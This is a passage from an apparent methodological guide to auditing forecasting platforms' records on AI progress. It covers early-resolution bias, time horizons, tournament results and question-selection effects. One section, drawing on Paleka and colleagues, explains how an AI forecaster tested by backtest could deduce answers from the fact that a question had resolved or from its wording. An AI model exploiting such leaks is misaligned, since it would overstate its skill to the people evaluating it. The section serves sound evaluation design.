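He did not apply the check to numeric and binary questions, because he thought the selection effect did not arise there. This is reasonable for most numeric questions, since their answer is a value at a fixed time. The 16 resolved numeric questions with a clear bearing on the pace of progress split evenly, 8 on the faster side of the forecast and 8 on the slower. But only 2 of the 16 answers fell in the middle half of the forecast range. With calibrated forecasts, 8 would be expected, and the chance of 2 or fewer would be about 0.2% if the questions were independent. The community's numeric forecasts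 were overconfident, and early resolution is unlikely to be the reason.

For binary questions, Dillon's assumption is wrong in principle. The 41 he analysed all set a deadline for some development, so most could resolve early only as yes. After he reversed three negatively worded questions, the community's probabilities implied about 17.5 yeses, but only 11 occurred. If the questions were independent and the probabilities correct, 11 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dillon thought the true chance was higher, because AI developments tend to speed up or slow down together. When he repeated the calculation with forecasts at the 25th percentile of forecasters, which implied 13.7 yeses, the chance of 11 or fewer rose to 25%.

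Early resolution cannot explain this shortage of yeses, because it adds them. Suppose 3 of the 11 yeses came from questions that were not yet due, with average forecasts. Without them, the community would have expected 16.2 yeses and seen 8, so the gap would grow from 6.5 to 8.2. Dillon concluded that there was weak evidence of forecasters expecting AI events too soon. That conclusion holds despite the error and may even be understated. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, Dillon's earlier work on Metaculus and another site, PredictionBook, also found that forecasters overestimated the chance of a yes.

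The error was probably small as well. The resolved binary questions all had horizons under a year, with a median of 77 days. If a site opens 77-day questions at a steady rate for three years, only about 7% of them are pending at any moment, so few noes are missing. If they were ten-year questions, all would be pending or resolved early. However, Dillon did not specify whether the 77 days ran to the scheduled date or the actual one. If they ran to the actual date, some of the short horizons could be the result of early resolution, and only the original schedule would show how many.

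The Brier score on the same 41 questions did not reveal the shortage of yeses. It was 0.2027, almost exactly the 0.2032 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster with those probabilities would expect. Comparing the number of yeses with the number expected is therefore a useful separate test, and the one that early resolutions distort most directly.

Dillon's data also included overdue questions that were left unresolved, a problem the due-question rule cannot fix. These questions belong in the set because they were due, but they have no recorded outcome. Eighteen months after the study, the author who had promised to resolve up to 40 of them had still not done so, and had not replied when Dillon asked again. Dillon's main result used 41 binary questions, so the unresolved group could be almost as large. Noes may well be over-represented in it, since a missed deadline attracts less attention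 than an announcement. The auditor can often settle such questions from public sources, and should mark those outcomes as the auditor's own.

### When the fact of resolution gives away the answer

Early resolutions cause a different error when researchers test AI systems as forecasters. New questions take months to resolve, so researchers often use a backtest. They give the system an old question, try to restrict it to information from before a certain date, and compare its forecast with the known outcome. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system that knows it is in a backtest can sometimes deduce the answer. In their example, a time traveller from 2035 asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller can already grade the answer, it must be yes, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2040.

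The same deduction works when the answer is no. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher uses the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have resolved by 2025 if the answer was no.

Paleka and colleagues searched existing test sets for questions that had resolved before their deadline. Halawi and colleagues had selected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, without checking whether their deadlines had also passed by then. One asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early and so required no forecasting. The share was at least 10% in a dataset by Tao and colleagues of questions resolved by August 2024.

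Human forecasters who answered these questions while they were open had no such clue, so the leak can make an AI system look better by comparison. If a system would average 0.20 on ordinary questions, deducing the answers to 10% of the set lowers its average to 0.18, and deducing 3.8% lowers it to about 0.192. These differences are small, but they could decide a close comparison between a system and the human crowd. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that any system exploited the leak or that published results would change without it.

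The wording of questions written after the event can reveal more about the answers. Some researchers have used language models to write forecasting questions from news articles, which mostly cover things that happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on one such dataset, giving it only the wording of the questions. It answered over 80% of the yes/no questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The same method reached 55% on Metaculus questions and 59% on Manifold questions, so their wording reveals far less.

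For backtests, Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been checked by the time of the evaluation. For questions with a deadline, this is the due-question rule, and it would have excluded the question about Sudan until 2036. They acknowledge that it reduces the number of usable questions, which is already small for new AI systems because little time has passed since their training data ended. A question must both open and fall due within that time, or the training data could include part of the question's history.

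## Checking how far ahead the scored questions looked

Scoring only due questions removes the bias from early resolutions, but it also removes nearly all long-range forecasts from a young platform's record, because a ten-year question can't fall due until ten years after it opens. The auditor should therefore compare the time horizons of the scored questions with those of all the questions the platform asked.

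### Building a horizon table

For every question on the list, the auditor subtracts the date of the forecast reading from the scheduled resolution date, then groups the questions by the result into bands such as under one year, one to three years, three to five, five to ten, and over ten. For each band, the auditor counts the questions asked, due and scored. A band may have few scores because many of its questions are not yet due, in which case the auditor has to wait. If questions are due but have no score, the platform either annulled them or left them overdue.

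Counting the questions in each time band is safer than comparing averages, because a few very distant dates can dominate an average. In March 2023, Grilo found that the average Metaculus question ran for 27.6 years from publication to resolution, and the average question in the narrow AI category ran for 30.0 years. But about a twentieth of the site's categories had an average resolution date of 2161 or later, so the typical question probably ran for a much shorter time.

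A platform's age limits how many of its long-range questions have come due, even if it has always asked plenty of them. Suppose an eight-year-old site has opened 100 one-year, 100 five-year and 100 ten-year questions every year. So far, 700 of the one-year questions have come due, but only 300 of the five-year questions and none of the ten-year questions.

| Horizon | Asked | Due | Share of all due questions | Same share if the site grew by half each year |
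|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 800 | 700 | 70% | 87% |
| Five years | 800 | 300 | 30% | 13% |
| Ten years | 800 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

If a site has opened questions with a horizon of h years at a steady rate for A years, the share of them that is due is 1 − h/A, or zero if h is larger than A. Growth skews the record further toward short horizons, because most of a growing site's questions are recent. Metaculus started in 2015, so in March 2023 none of its due questions could have had a horizon of more than about eight years. In Dillon's study of AI questions, the median horizon of the resolved binary questions was only 77 days.

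Date questions need to be treated separately because their scheduled horizon can be far longer than the period people were forecasting. *AI wins IOI gold medal* (qumeric, 2022) concerned the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The question opened in September 2022 with a closing date of 31 December 2079, a scheduled horizon of 57 years, but resolved after 29 months, in February 2025. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) has a scheduled resolution date in January 2100, although the community's median forecast was at one point 28 August 2026.

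Neither question tests whether people can forecast half a century ahead. As with early resolutions, the auditor can instead read the forecast at fixed dates, such as one, three and ten years after it was made. Each reading has its own horizon and due date.

### Metaculus's scores by horizon

The fullest breakdown for Metaculus covers all subjects and dates from early 2023. Metaculus does not seem to have published a newer one.

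| Forecast read | Questions | Metaculus Prediction | Community prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 1,710 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| One month before | 1,463 | 0.106 | 0.112 |
| Six months before | 777 | 0.109 | 0.127 |
| One year before | 334 | 0.111 | 0.145 |
| Three years before | 57 | 0.104 | 0.133 |
| Five years before | 8 | 0.182 | 0.278 |

Only a fifth of the scored questions had a forecast a year before resolution, and 3% had one three years before. In the narrow AI category, none of the 46 scored questions had a forecast five years before resolution, and one had a forecast three years before. On that question, the community's three-year forecast was 54 percentage points from the outcome and the Metaculus Prediction was 8 points from it. Grilo told a reader who wanted to cite the site's record on future catastrophes that the record did not yet contain data about long-range questions.

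The Metaculus Prediction's score is almost flat between one month and three years before resolution, at 0.106 and 0.104. The community's score worsens up to one year and then improves slightly. As with the AI scores, the rows cover different questions, so the flat score doesn't show that Metaculus forecasts three years ahead about as well as one month ahead. Any question with a forecast three years before resolution must have opened by early 2020, and any with a five-year history by early 2018, when the site was about three years old. Those few old questions may have been easier than the 1,463 in the one-month row.

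The five-year row has only eight questions, too few to support any conclusion. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, so one question resolving the other way can move the average by 0.10. That is more than the difference between the Metaculus Prediction's scores at three and five years.

The results are also distorted if the site counted back from the date each question actually resolved, as the row labels suggest. In the ten-year example, the perfect forecaster gives each of 100 events a 30% chance. If those forecasts never change, about 16 events happen in the first five years, about 14 happen in the next five, and 70 never do. Sorting the forecasts by the time they took to resolve gives a Brier score of 0.49 for the faster group and 0.16 for the slower one. The slower group's forecasts look three times as good, even though every question had the same horizon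 and every forecast was equally sound. The forecaster also seems to overestimate events in the slower group, where only 16% happened. Sorting by scheduled resolution date avoids both errors.

Older data from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record forecasts, has the same pattern. Dillon's *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* gives the actual Brier scores alongside the scores perfectly calibrated forecasters would expect with the same probabilities.

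| Time to resolution | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected if calibrated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 0.024 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.023 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.023 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 0.022 |

Scores were better on questions that looked further ahead, but the expected score improved by almost exactly the same amount. Forecasters gave more extreme probabilities, mostly low ones, on these questions, so the better scores are not a sign of greater skill.

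Dillon favors Simpson's paradox as the explanation, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Forecasts on a single question tend to get better as its resolution approaches, but questions with long histories may be easier than the rest. Dillon credits niplav, a pseudonymous blogger who studied about 45,000 forecasts from each of PredictionBook and Metaculus, with evidence that this happened.

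The average score also doesn't show that calibration was worse at long range. Dillon's fits to half the PredictionBook data implied that events given a 60% chance happened about 55% of the time when forecast less than a year ahead, and 41% of the time when forecast more than five years ahead. Dillon advised treating these fits with caution. Because he sorted forecasts by how long they took to resolve, some of the long-range shortfall could come from the distortion described above.

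Grilo found almost no correlation (0.01) between how long a question ran and its Brier score on 1,374 Metaculus questions, and Prieto found no effect of time horizon on accuracy in the questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Both studies used only resolved questions, so they also left out the long questions that were still open.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A tournament with a fixed list of questions makes it easy to compare the questions asked with those scored. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) on threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Hadshar, writing with the institute, divides the 169 participants into 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Superforecasters are people with a record of accuracy on shorter-run questions in earlier tournaments.

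The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports known outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions, or 22%. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, and some questions run to 2050 or 2100. For the resolved AI questions, the institute gives the probability that each group of forecasters had assigned to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
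|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts, even though they were forecasting less than three years ahead. Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were nearly equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

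The Olympiad result needs care because that question asked for the year in which an AI would win gold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the 38 questions as near-term questions that resolved by mid-2025, which may or may not include July, so it is unclear whether the Olympiad question is one of them. The institute does average the Olympiad result with the three benchmarks.

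Whether or not it is one of the 38, the question could be resolved in 2025 only because the event had happened, so it has the surprisingly-early bias, which the questions about a benchmark score on a fixed date do not have. The result was also close. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), systems from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. A harder set of problems might have left the question unresolved for at least another year.

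Leaving out the Olympiad question raises the average probability to 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for experts, so the experts still did better on AI. An auditor who keeps it should score every date question in the tournament as of the same day, including questions about events that had not yet happened. One such question asked when a single AI system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three other tests. The median answer was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts, and both groups put the chance of it happening by 2025 below 5%.

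On the Olympiad question alone, scored as a forecast of gold by July 2025, superforecasters have a Brier score of 0.95 and experts 0.84. Both groups have Brier scores near zero on the Turing test question, so averaging the two questions makes their errors look half as large, though experts still have the lower score (0.42, against 0.48 for superforecasters).

The institute also tested whether the participants who had been most accurate so far held particular views on long-term risk, and found that they did not. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-range accuracy may still predict long-range accuracy, since nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2100. But choosing the most accurate participants so far would not settle the disagreement about risk.

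A weak relationship could also have gone undetected. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If half the variation in measured accuracy were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would shrink to 0.14.

### From short-range to long-range accuracy

People who rely on short-range records often have little other evidence. Dillon points out that a forecaster can make few independent long-range forecasts in a lifetime, and that waiting ten years for feedback makes learning slow. There is some evidence that forecasting skill carries over from one topic to another, which is a reason to expect it to carry over from short horizons to long ones too.

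That expectation is hard to test. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that most arguments on either side rest on a few chosen examples, and that a proper experiment would take at least ten years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the subject as having slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

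The best general evidence comes from forecasts that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgment, collected in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last deadline had passed in 2022. Participants had estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that particular borders would change. Because every forecast had reached its fixed deadline, early resolutions could not bias the result.

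The follow-up commentary *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024) reports how well the study's forecasters separated events that happened from those that did not, measured by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Forecasts | AUC at 5 years | AUC at 25 years |
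|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

All of these are far better than guessing, even at 25 years. The study also gives some support to the idea that short-range skill carries over to longer ranges. Specialists had an edge on nuclear weapons at five years, and their accuracy hardly declined afterwards. They had no edge on borders, where the average Brier score worsened by 0.005 for each extra year, compared with 0.002 on nuclear weapons. Part of this worsening is automatic, because these rare events become more likely over 25 years and so harder to score well on.

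However, the researchers chose these topics to give forecasters a good chance of doing well. They looked for variables that change slowly, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing over 25 years. The sample was also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The five nuclear events in the 25-year data involved only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea each counted twice. Specialists on average gave Iran a 52% chance of going nuclear. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the specialists' advantage would have vanished quickly if Iran had gone nuclear and set off a chain reaction in the region.

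The AUC also depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their size, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. A forecaster could therefore rank AI developments correctly and still expect them all decades too late. This matters because disputes about long-range AI forecasts are mostly about how soon something will happen.

The commentary attributes the difference between the two topics to what the political scientist Daniel Treisman calls causal regularity. Countries need certain means and motives to build nuclear weapons, and specialists can learn to recognise them, but borders change for too many reasons. On this view, short-range accuracy should be a better guide to long-range accuracy where the same causes keep operating. A benchmark score a year or two ahead may follow a measurable trend. Human-level AI by 2050 could depend on inventions, laws or economic changes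 that no current trend reflects, so success in forecasting the benchmark score is only weak evidence of success in forecasting human-level AI.

Even within AI, accuracy a year ahead may not extend to three years. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts for 2025 were right or fairly close on four benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, a cybersecurity test called Cybench. The XPT's forecasts from 2022 did much worse. But the forecasters, benchmarks and period also differed, so the longer horizon is only one possible explanation.

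The XPT's misses on AI are some evidence that the superforecasters' long-range AI dates were also too late. But all four AI results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Dillon warns that long-range forecasts often share a source of error, as when the pandemic affected many predictions made in 2015.

The institute's newer surveys still combine questions that will soon have answers with others that will not. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists forecast the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluation group METR had measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of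 Anthropic's Mythos model. Panelists also forecast when artificial general intelligence would exist, if it arrives before 2100. The experts' median was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI to arrive 14 years later than experts did. The 2026 survey used a different definition and different participants, but the shift would make sense if superforecasters had moved their long-range dates earlier because of their short-range misses. No one knows yet whether the new dates are more accurate, so an auditor should leave the long-range bands of the horizon table unscored. Reweighting by horizon can correct for bands with few scored questions, but not for bands with none.

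## Judging which questions were written in the first place

A horizon table includes only the questions a platform published, so it can't show which subjects nobody asked about. The covariance equation has the same limit because it requires a defined set of questions, and no one can list everything that someone might have asked about AI. The auditor can still work out which kinds of questions the writers favour, whether their choices raise or lower the score, and how many important developments had a question written about them beforehand.

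### Why writers choose visible trends

Questions about published numbers are the easiest to resolve. Metaculus recommends numerical data that a reliable public source publishes regularly, and its 15-minute limit on staff effort also encourages writers to use such data. Looking up the top score on a leaderboard takes a minute, but finding out how much of the work at AI companies is done by AI systems could take weeks unless someone publishes a suitable figure. When a concept is too vague to resolve, such as the decline of the United States as a world power, Metaculus suggests replacing it with several specific questions, such as whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings. These replacements tend to be about things that someone already measures.

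Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market, filters proposals even more strictly. According to Kalshi's *Where do markets come from*, its reviewers check that a market is hard to manipulate, does not encourage harm and has a reputable source for its outcome, and they reject the vast majority of submissions. Kalshi's *Suggesting a New Market* tells users to supply the settlement source and closing date. Kalshi also says that most of its markets began as user suggestions, so a question is unlikely to be listed if the person proposing it can't think of a source.

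Metaculus also discourages questions that could reward harmful acts, with exceptions for those of wide public interest. The rule is sensible, but it makes questions about AI-assisted attacks harder to publish, and such attacks are among the outcomes that people worried about AI most want forecast.

Current news influences which questions get written because writers need an audience. Metaculus wants topics that will interest at least some other users, and it recommends quoting public figures' predictions to show why a question matters, which is easiest for subjects already under discussion. Manifold has rewarded popular questions with mana, its play money. Its *Guidance for running a market* offered creators 5 mana for each of a question's first 50 traders and 1 mana for each additional trader. Creators could lose the bonus on a question that can never resolve, such as "Will all humans die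 by AI?" A post on the site, *Bring back the "Subsidized" toggle* (2025), reports that Manifold stopped distinguishing subsidised markets from others in 2024, so these terms may apply only to older questions.

Traders on different sites are interested in different topics. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasters that takes some of its questions from forecasting platforms. Of its 914 Polymarket questions, 468 were about sports and only 15 were about science and technology. Of its 722 Metaculus questions, 172 were about science and technology. An AI's record on Polymarket questions may therefore be based on a small and unusual part of the site.

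Sponsors can pay for questions that traders would ignore, but they have to choose between precision and relevance. *Forecasters what do they know* explains that broad questions drive away forecasters who don't want to predict the whims of whoever resolves them, while narrow ones miss what the sponsor cares about. Many questions in Metaculus's tournament on clean meat (meat grown from cells) were variations on one another. Ten variations count ten times in an average score but may provide little more evidence than one. The forecasting company Good Judgment writes clusters of specific questions that together bear on a broad one, as Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights* explains. This makes the questions more relevant, but their outcomes are still likely to depend on one another.

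### Easy trends and deliberate coin flips

Smooth trends are easy to forecast, so a forecaster's record looks good if it contains many questions about them. But writers often look for uncertain questions, on which even the best possible forecaster scores badly. The same trend can produce either kind of question, depending on where the writer puts the threshold. Suppose the best possible forecast of a benchmark's year-end score is a normal distribution centred on 70%, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

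| Question | Correct probability of yes | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Will the score exceed 62%? | 98% | 0.02 |
| Will the score exceed 66%? | 84% | 0.13 |
| Will the score exceed 70%? | 50% | 0.25 |

The forecaster knows the same amount in each row, but the expected score is over ten times worse in the last row than in the first.

Some writers aim for the last row. *Best practices*, a guide to writing AI forecasting questions, lists failing to set an adjustable number where it maximises uncertainty as a fault. Its example is a question about whether global investment in AI research and development would be below $100 trillion in 2020, to which the answer was obvious. A threshold between about $30 billion and $100 billion might have made the question interesting.

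IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, applied a similar rule in its forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. If the correct probabilities were spread evenly over that range, a perfect forecaster would have an average Brier score of 0.197, compared with 0.167 if they were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Leaving out near-certain questions makes it easier to tell good forecasters from bad ones, but the resulting average can't be compared with one from an ordinary platform.

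Ordinary platforms have many questions about unlikely events. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that 12% of 200 platform questions in ForecastBench resolved yes, with 11% on Polymarket, 15% on Metaculus and 18% on Manifold. Someone who answered 12% every time would have scored 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106. That looks much better than the 0.207 Metaculus reported for its community on AI questions, but it requires no knowledge of any individual question.

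The auditor can correct for some of this by comparing each score with the score from always answering the base rate, meaning the share of similar questions that resolve yes. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) does this category by category for a sample of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. The improvement over the baseline is

skill = 1 − (Brier score / baseline Brier score)

A forecaster who scores 0.100 where the baseline is 0.106 has improved on it by 6%. One who scores 0.20 where the baseline is 0.25 has improved by 20%, despite having the worse raw score.

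Uncertain questions dominate the average score. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about coin-flip events and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing more about the coin flips averages 0.125. Another who gives every rare event a 5% chance but cuts the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, which ranks higher because lower scores are better. If the rare events are disasters, many readers would prefer the first forecaster, so an audit should report rare-event questions separately.

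The auditor can group the early forecasts by probability to see which effect is stronger in a particular record. If most are below 10% or above 90%, the questions were probably easy and the raw score overstates the forecasters' skill. If most are near 50%, a mediocre score may be the best anyone could have achieved. This check relies on the forecasters' own probabilities, so it fails if they were badly overconfident.

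### The questions Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019

The choice of topics can also determine whether forecasters seem too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI. The clearest example is the set of 111 questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved.

Prieto looked at where each outcome fell in the distribution that forecasters had predicted. An outcome at the 80th percentile meant that forecasters had given an 80% chance to a lower value. Prieto reversed the scale for questions where lower numbers meant faster progress, so a high percentile always meant that AI had advanced faster than expected. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, the percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100.

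Across all the resolved questions, Prieto could not distinguish the percentiles from an even spread. The four categories looked different.

| Category | What the questions covered | Forecasts of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best results on machine learning tests | Too low |
| Computing power | Chip performance per dollar, total power of the top 500 supercomputers | Too high |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a subfield | Too high |
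| Economy | Value of technology companies, weight of IT in the S&P 500 share index | Slightly too high, but consistent with no bias |

The errors went in opposite directions and cancelled out when Prieto pooled the questions. The finding of no bias therefore depended on the mix of questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. Suppose outcomes averaged the 65th percentile of the forecasts on benchmark questions and the 40th on all others. If 40% of the questions were about benchmarks, the overall average would be 50, and the forecasters would seem unbiased. With 80% it would be 60, and they would seem to have underestimated AI. With 10% it would be 42.5, and they would seem to have overestimated it.

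Prieto says the pattern fits a world where AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while public attention and practical effects lag behind, but gives several reasons for doubt. The top supercomputers mostly run numerical simulations, and some have no graphics chips, so their total power is a poor measure of AI progress. The number of papers published in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the forecasts also came due before, or very soon after, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Prieto adds that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

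Supercomputer power and paper counts are published regularly, which makes them convenient for question writers. If they are poor measures of AI progress, the forecasts that were too high on them don't show that forecasters expected too much of AI itself. Removing those questions would leave benchmarks and economic indicators, and little would then offset the benchmark errors.

The forecasts were also too confident in one direction. When they were too optimistic, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and 50th. With well-calibrated forecasts, four times as many outcomes would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

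The average log score at closing was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus. A forecast spread evenly over the question's range scores zero, and higher scores are better. About 70% of the forecasts beat the even spread. Prieto suggests that the questions may have been harder than usual, or that forecasters may have put less effort into them despite the prize money.

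The way the questions were written could account for much of the gap between the scores of 0.701 and 2.17. Many closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus, so forecasters had less information at closing than on a typical question. The scores also depend on how wide a range the writer sets. If the range doubles and the forecast stays the same, a uniform distribution over the range becomes half as dense, and the forecast's score rises by 1 on a base-2 logarithmic scale. On that scale, ranges 2.8 times as wide would have closed the whole gap.

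The finding that the horizon made no difference is weaker than it sounds. Prieto mostly compared forecasts less than a year ahead with forecasts about two years ahead, because the longest-running questions had not resolved. The 95% interval for the effect on the log score ran from −0.002 to 0.002 per unit of time. If the unit was a day, the interval includes changes of up to about 0.7 per year, which is as large as the average score.

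### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A more recent set avoids the problem of unresolved long-range questions because all its questions had the same deadline, the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents. The organisers recruited mainly through social media and the newsletter of AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI. According to Epoch AI, half the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

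The organisers wanted to track a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research, so about half the questions were on related benchmarks. The last column below shows the rise forecast by the median respondent divided by the actual rise, so 1 is exactly right and values below 1 mean the forecast was too low.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast rise ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
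| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.44 |
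| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 8.9 |

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast came from two errors that cancelled out. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards, so an auditor who keeps only the combined median would miss both errors.

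Some outdated starting figures also affected the results. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The $4.7 billion revenue figure used an August 2024 number for OpenAI, and Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have taken $6.4 billion to about $22 billion. By this calculation, the outdated baseline accounts for roughly 40% of the error, and the rest came from underestimating growth.

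The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three questions resolved yes, for an average Brier score of 0.26. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no outcome because OpenAI dropped the category. In May 2025 the organisers had expected to annul the question on chemical and biological threats too, because OpenAI had changed its framework. Annulling it would have lowered the average to 0.14.

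Respondents would probably have looked more overconfident if more of the questions had been about AI's effects on the world. Some respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained the answer 81% of the time on average for the five benchmark questions, 58% for the revenue question and 73% for the public concern question. The average across all seven questions was 77%, which is nearly calibrated. If the organisers had instead asked two benchmark questions and five about real-world effects, and results on the new ones had matched those on the existing two, the average would have been 70%, which is clearly overconfident.

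Two questions are weak evidence for that estimate, and they do not show which direction the errors would take. Respondents expected too little revenue and too much public concern, so more questions about sales and investment might have made them look too pessimistic about AI, while more about politics and public opinion might have made them look too excited. The 2019 questions do not show the direction either, because forecasts on economic indicators in that set were slightly too high.

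Conclusions about the long-range future can depend on which questions were asked. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that respondents were about right on benchmarks, which would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for human-level machine intelligence in 2030, their median date. Revenue would instead suggest an earlier date, and public concern a later one.

The mix of questions affects individual rankings too. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, came third in the survey. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that these forecasts were too optimistic on almost every benchmark, while the revenue forecast of about $17 billion was much too low. A survey made up mostly of revenue questions could have had quite different leaders.

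### A test for missing questions

The auditor can estimate how much a platform overlooked by starting from events instead of questions. The auditor first takes a list of the main AI developments of 2025 and 2026 from a source that had no part in the forecasting, such as a news organisation's annual review, and finalises it before searching any platform. For each development, the auditor then looks for a question that was open at least six months earlier and whose answer depended on that development. The six-month requirement excludes questions written only after rumours had begun.

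The State of AI Report, an annual review by investors, recounts the year's events and scores its own predictions from the year before. Its account of events would be a better starting point for judging which questions were written, because the predictions cover only what someone had already thought of. For example, the report had predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake American labs on a major leaderboard, which counted as correct after the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on a web development leaderboard in July 2026.

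Three developments show how closely a question can match an event.

| Development | Question | Asked by | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released GPT-5, August 2025 | When will OpenAI announce GPT-5? (Metaculus) | March 2023 | Exact |
| AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | Will AI get at least bronze by the end of 2025? (Manifold) | May 2023 | Lower threshold |
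| Annualised revenue of three AI companies passed $30 billion, December 2025 | What will their combined revenue be? (AI Digest survey) | November 2024 | Exact for these companies |

The Manifold question, which Paleka and colleagues mention, was open more than two years before the result. But it asked about at least a bronze, and the probability of that is a poor guide to the chance of a gold, so an auditor should record the question as a partial match. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included a question that matched exactly.

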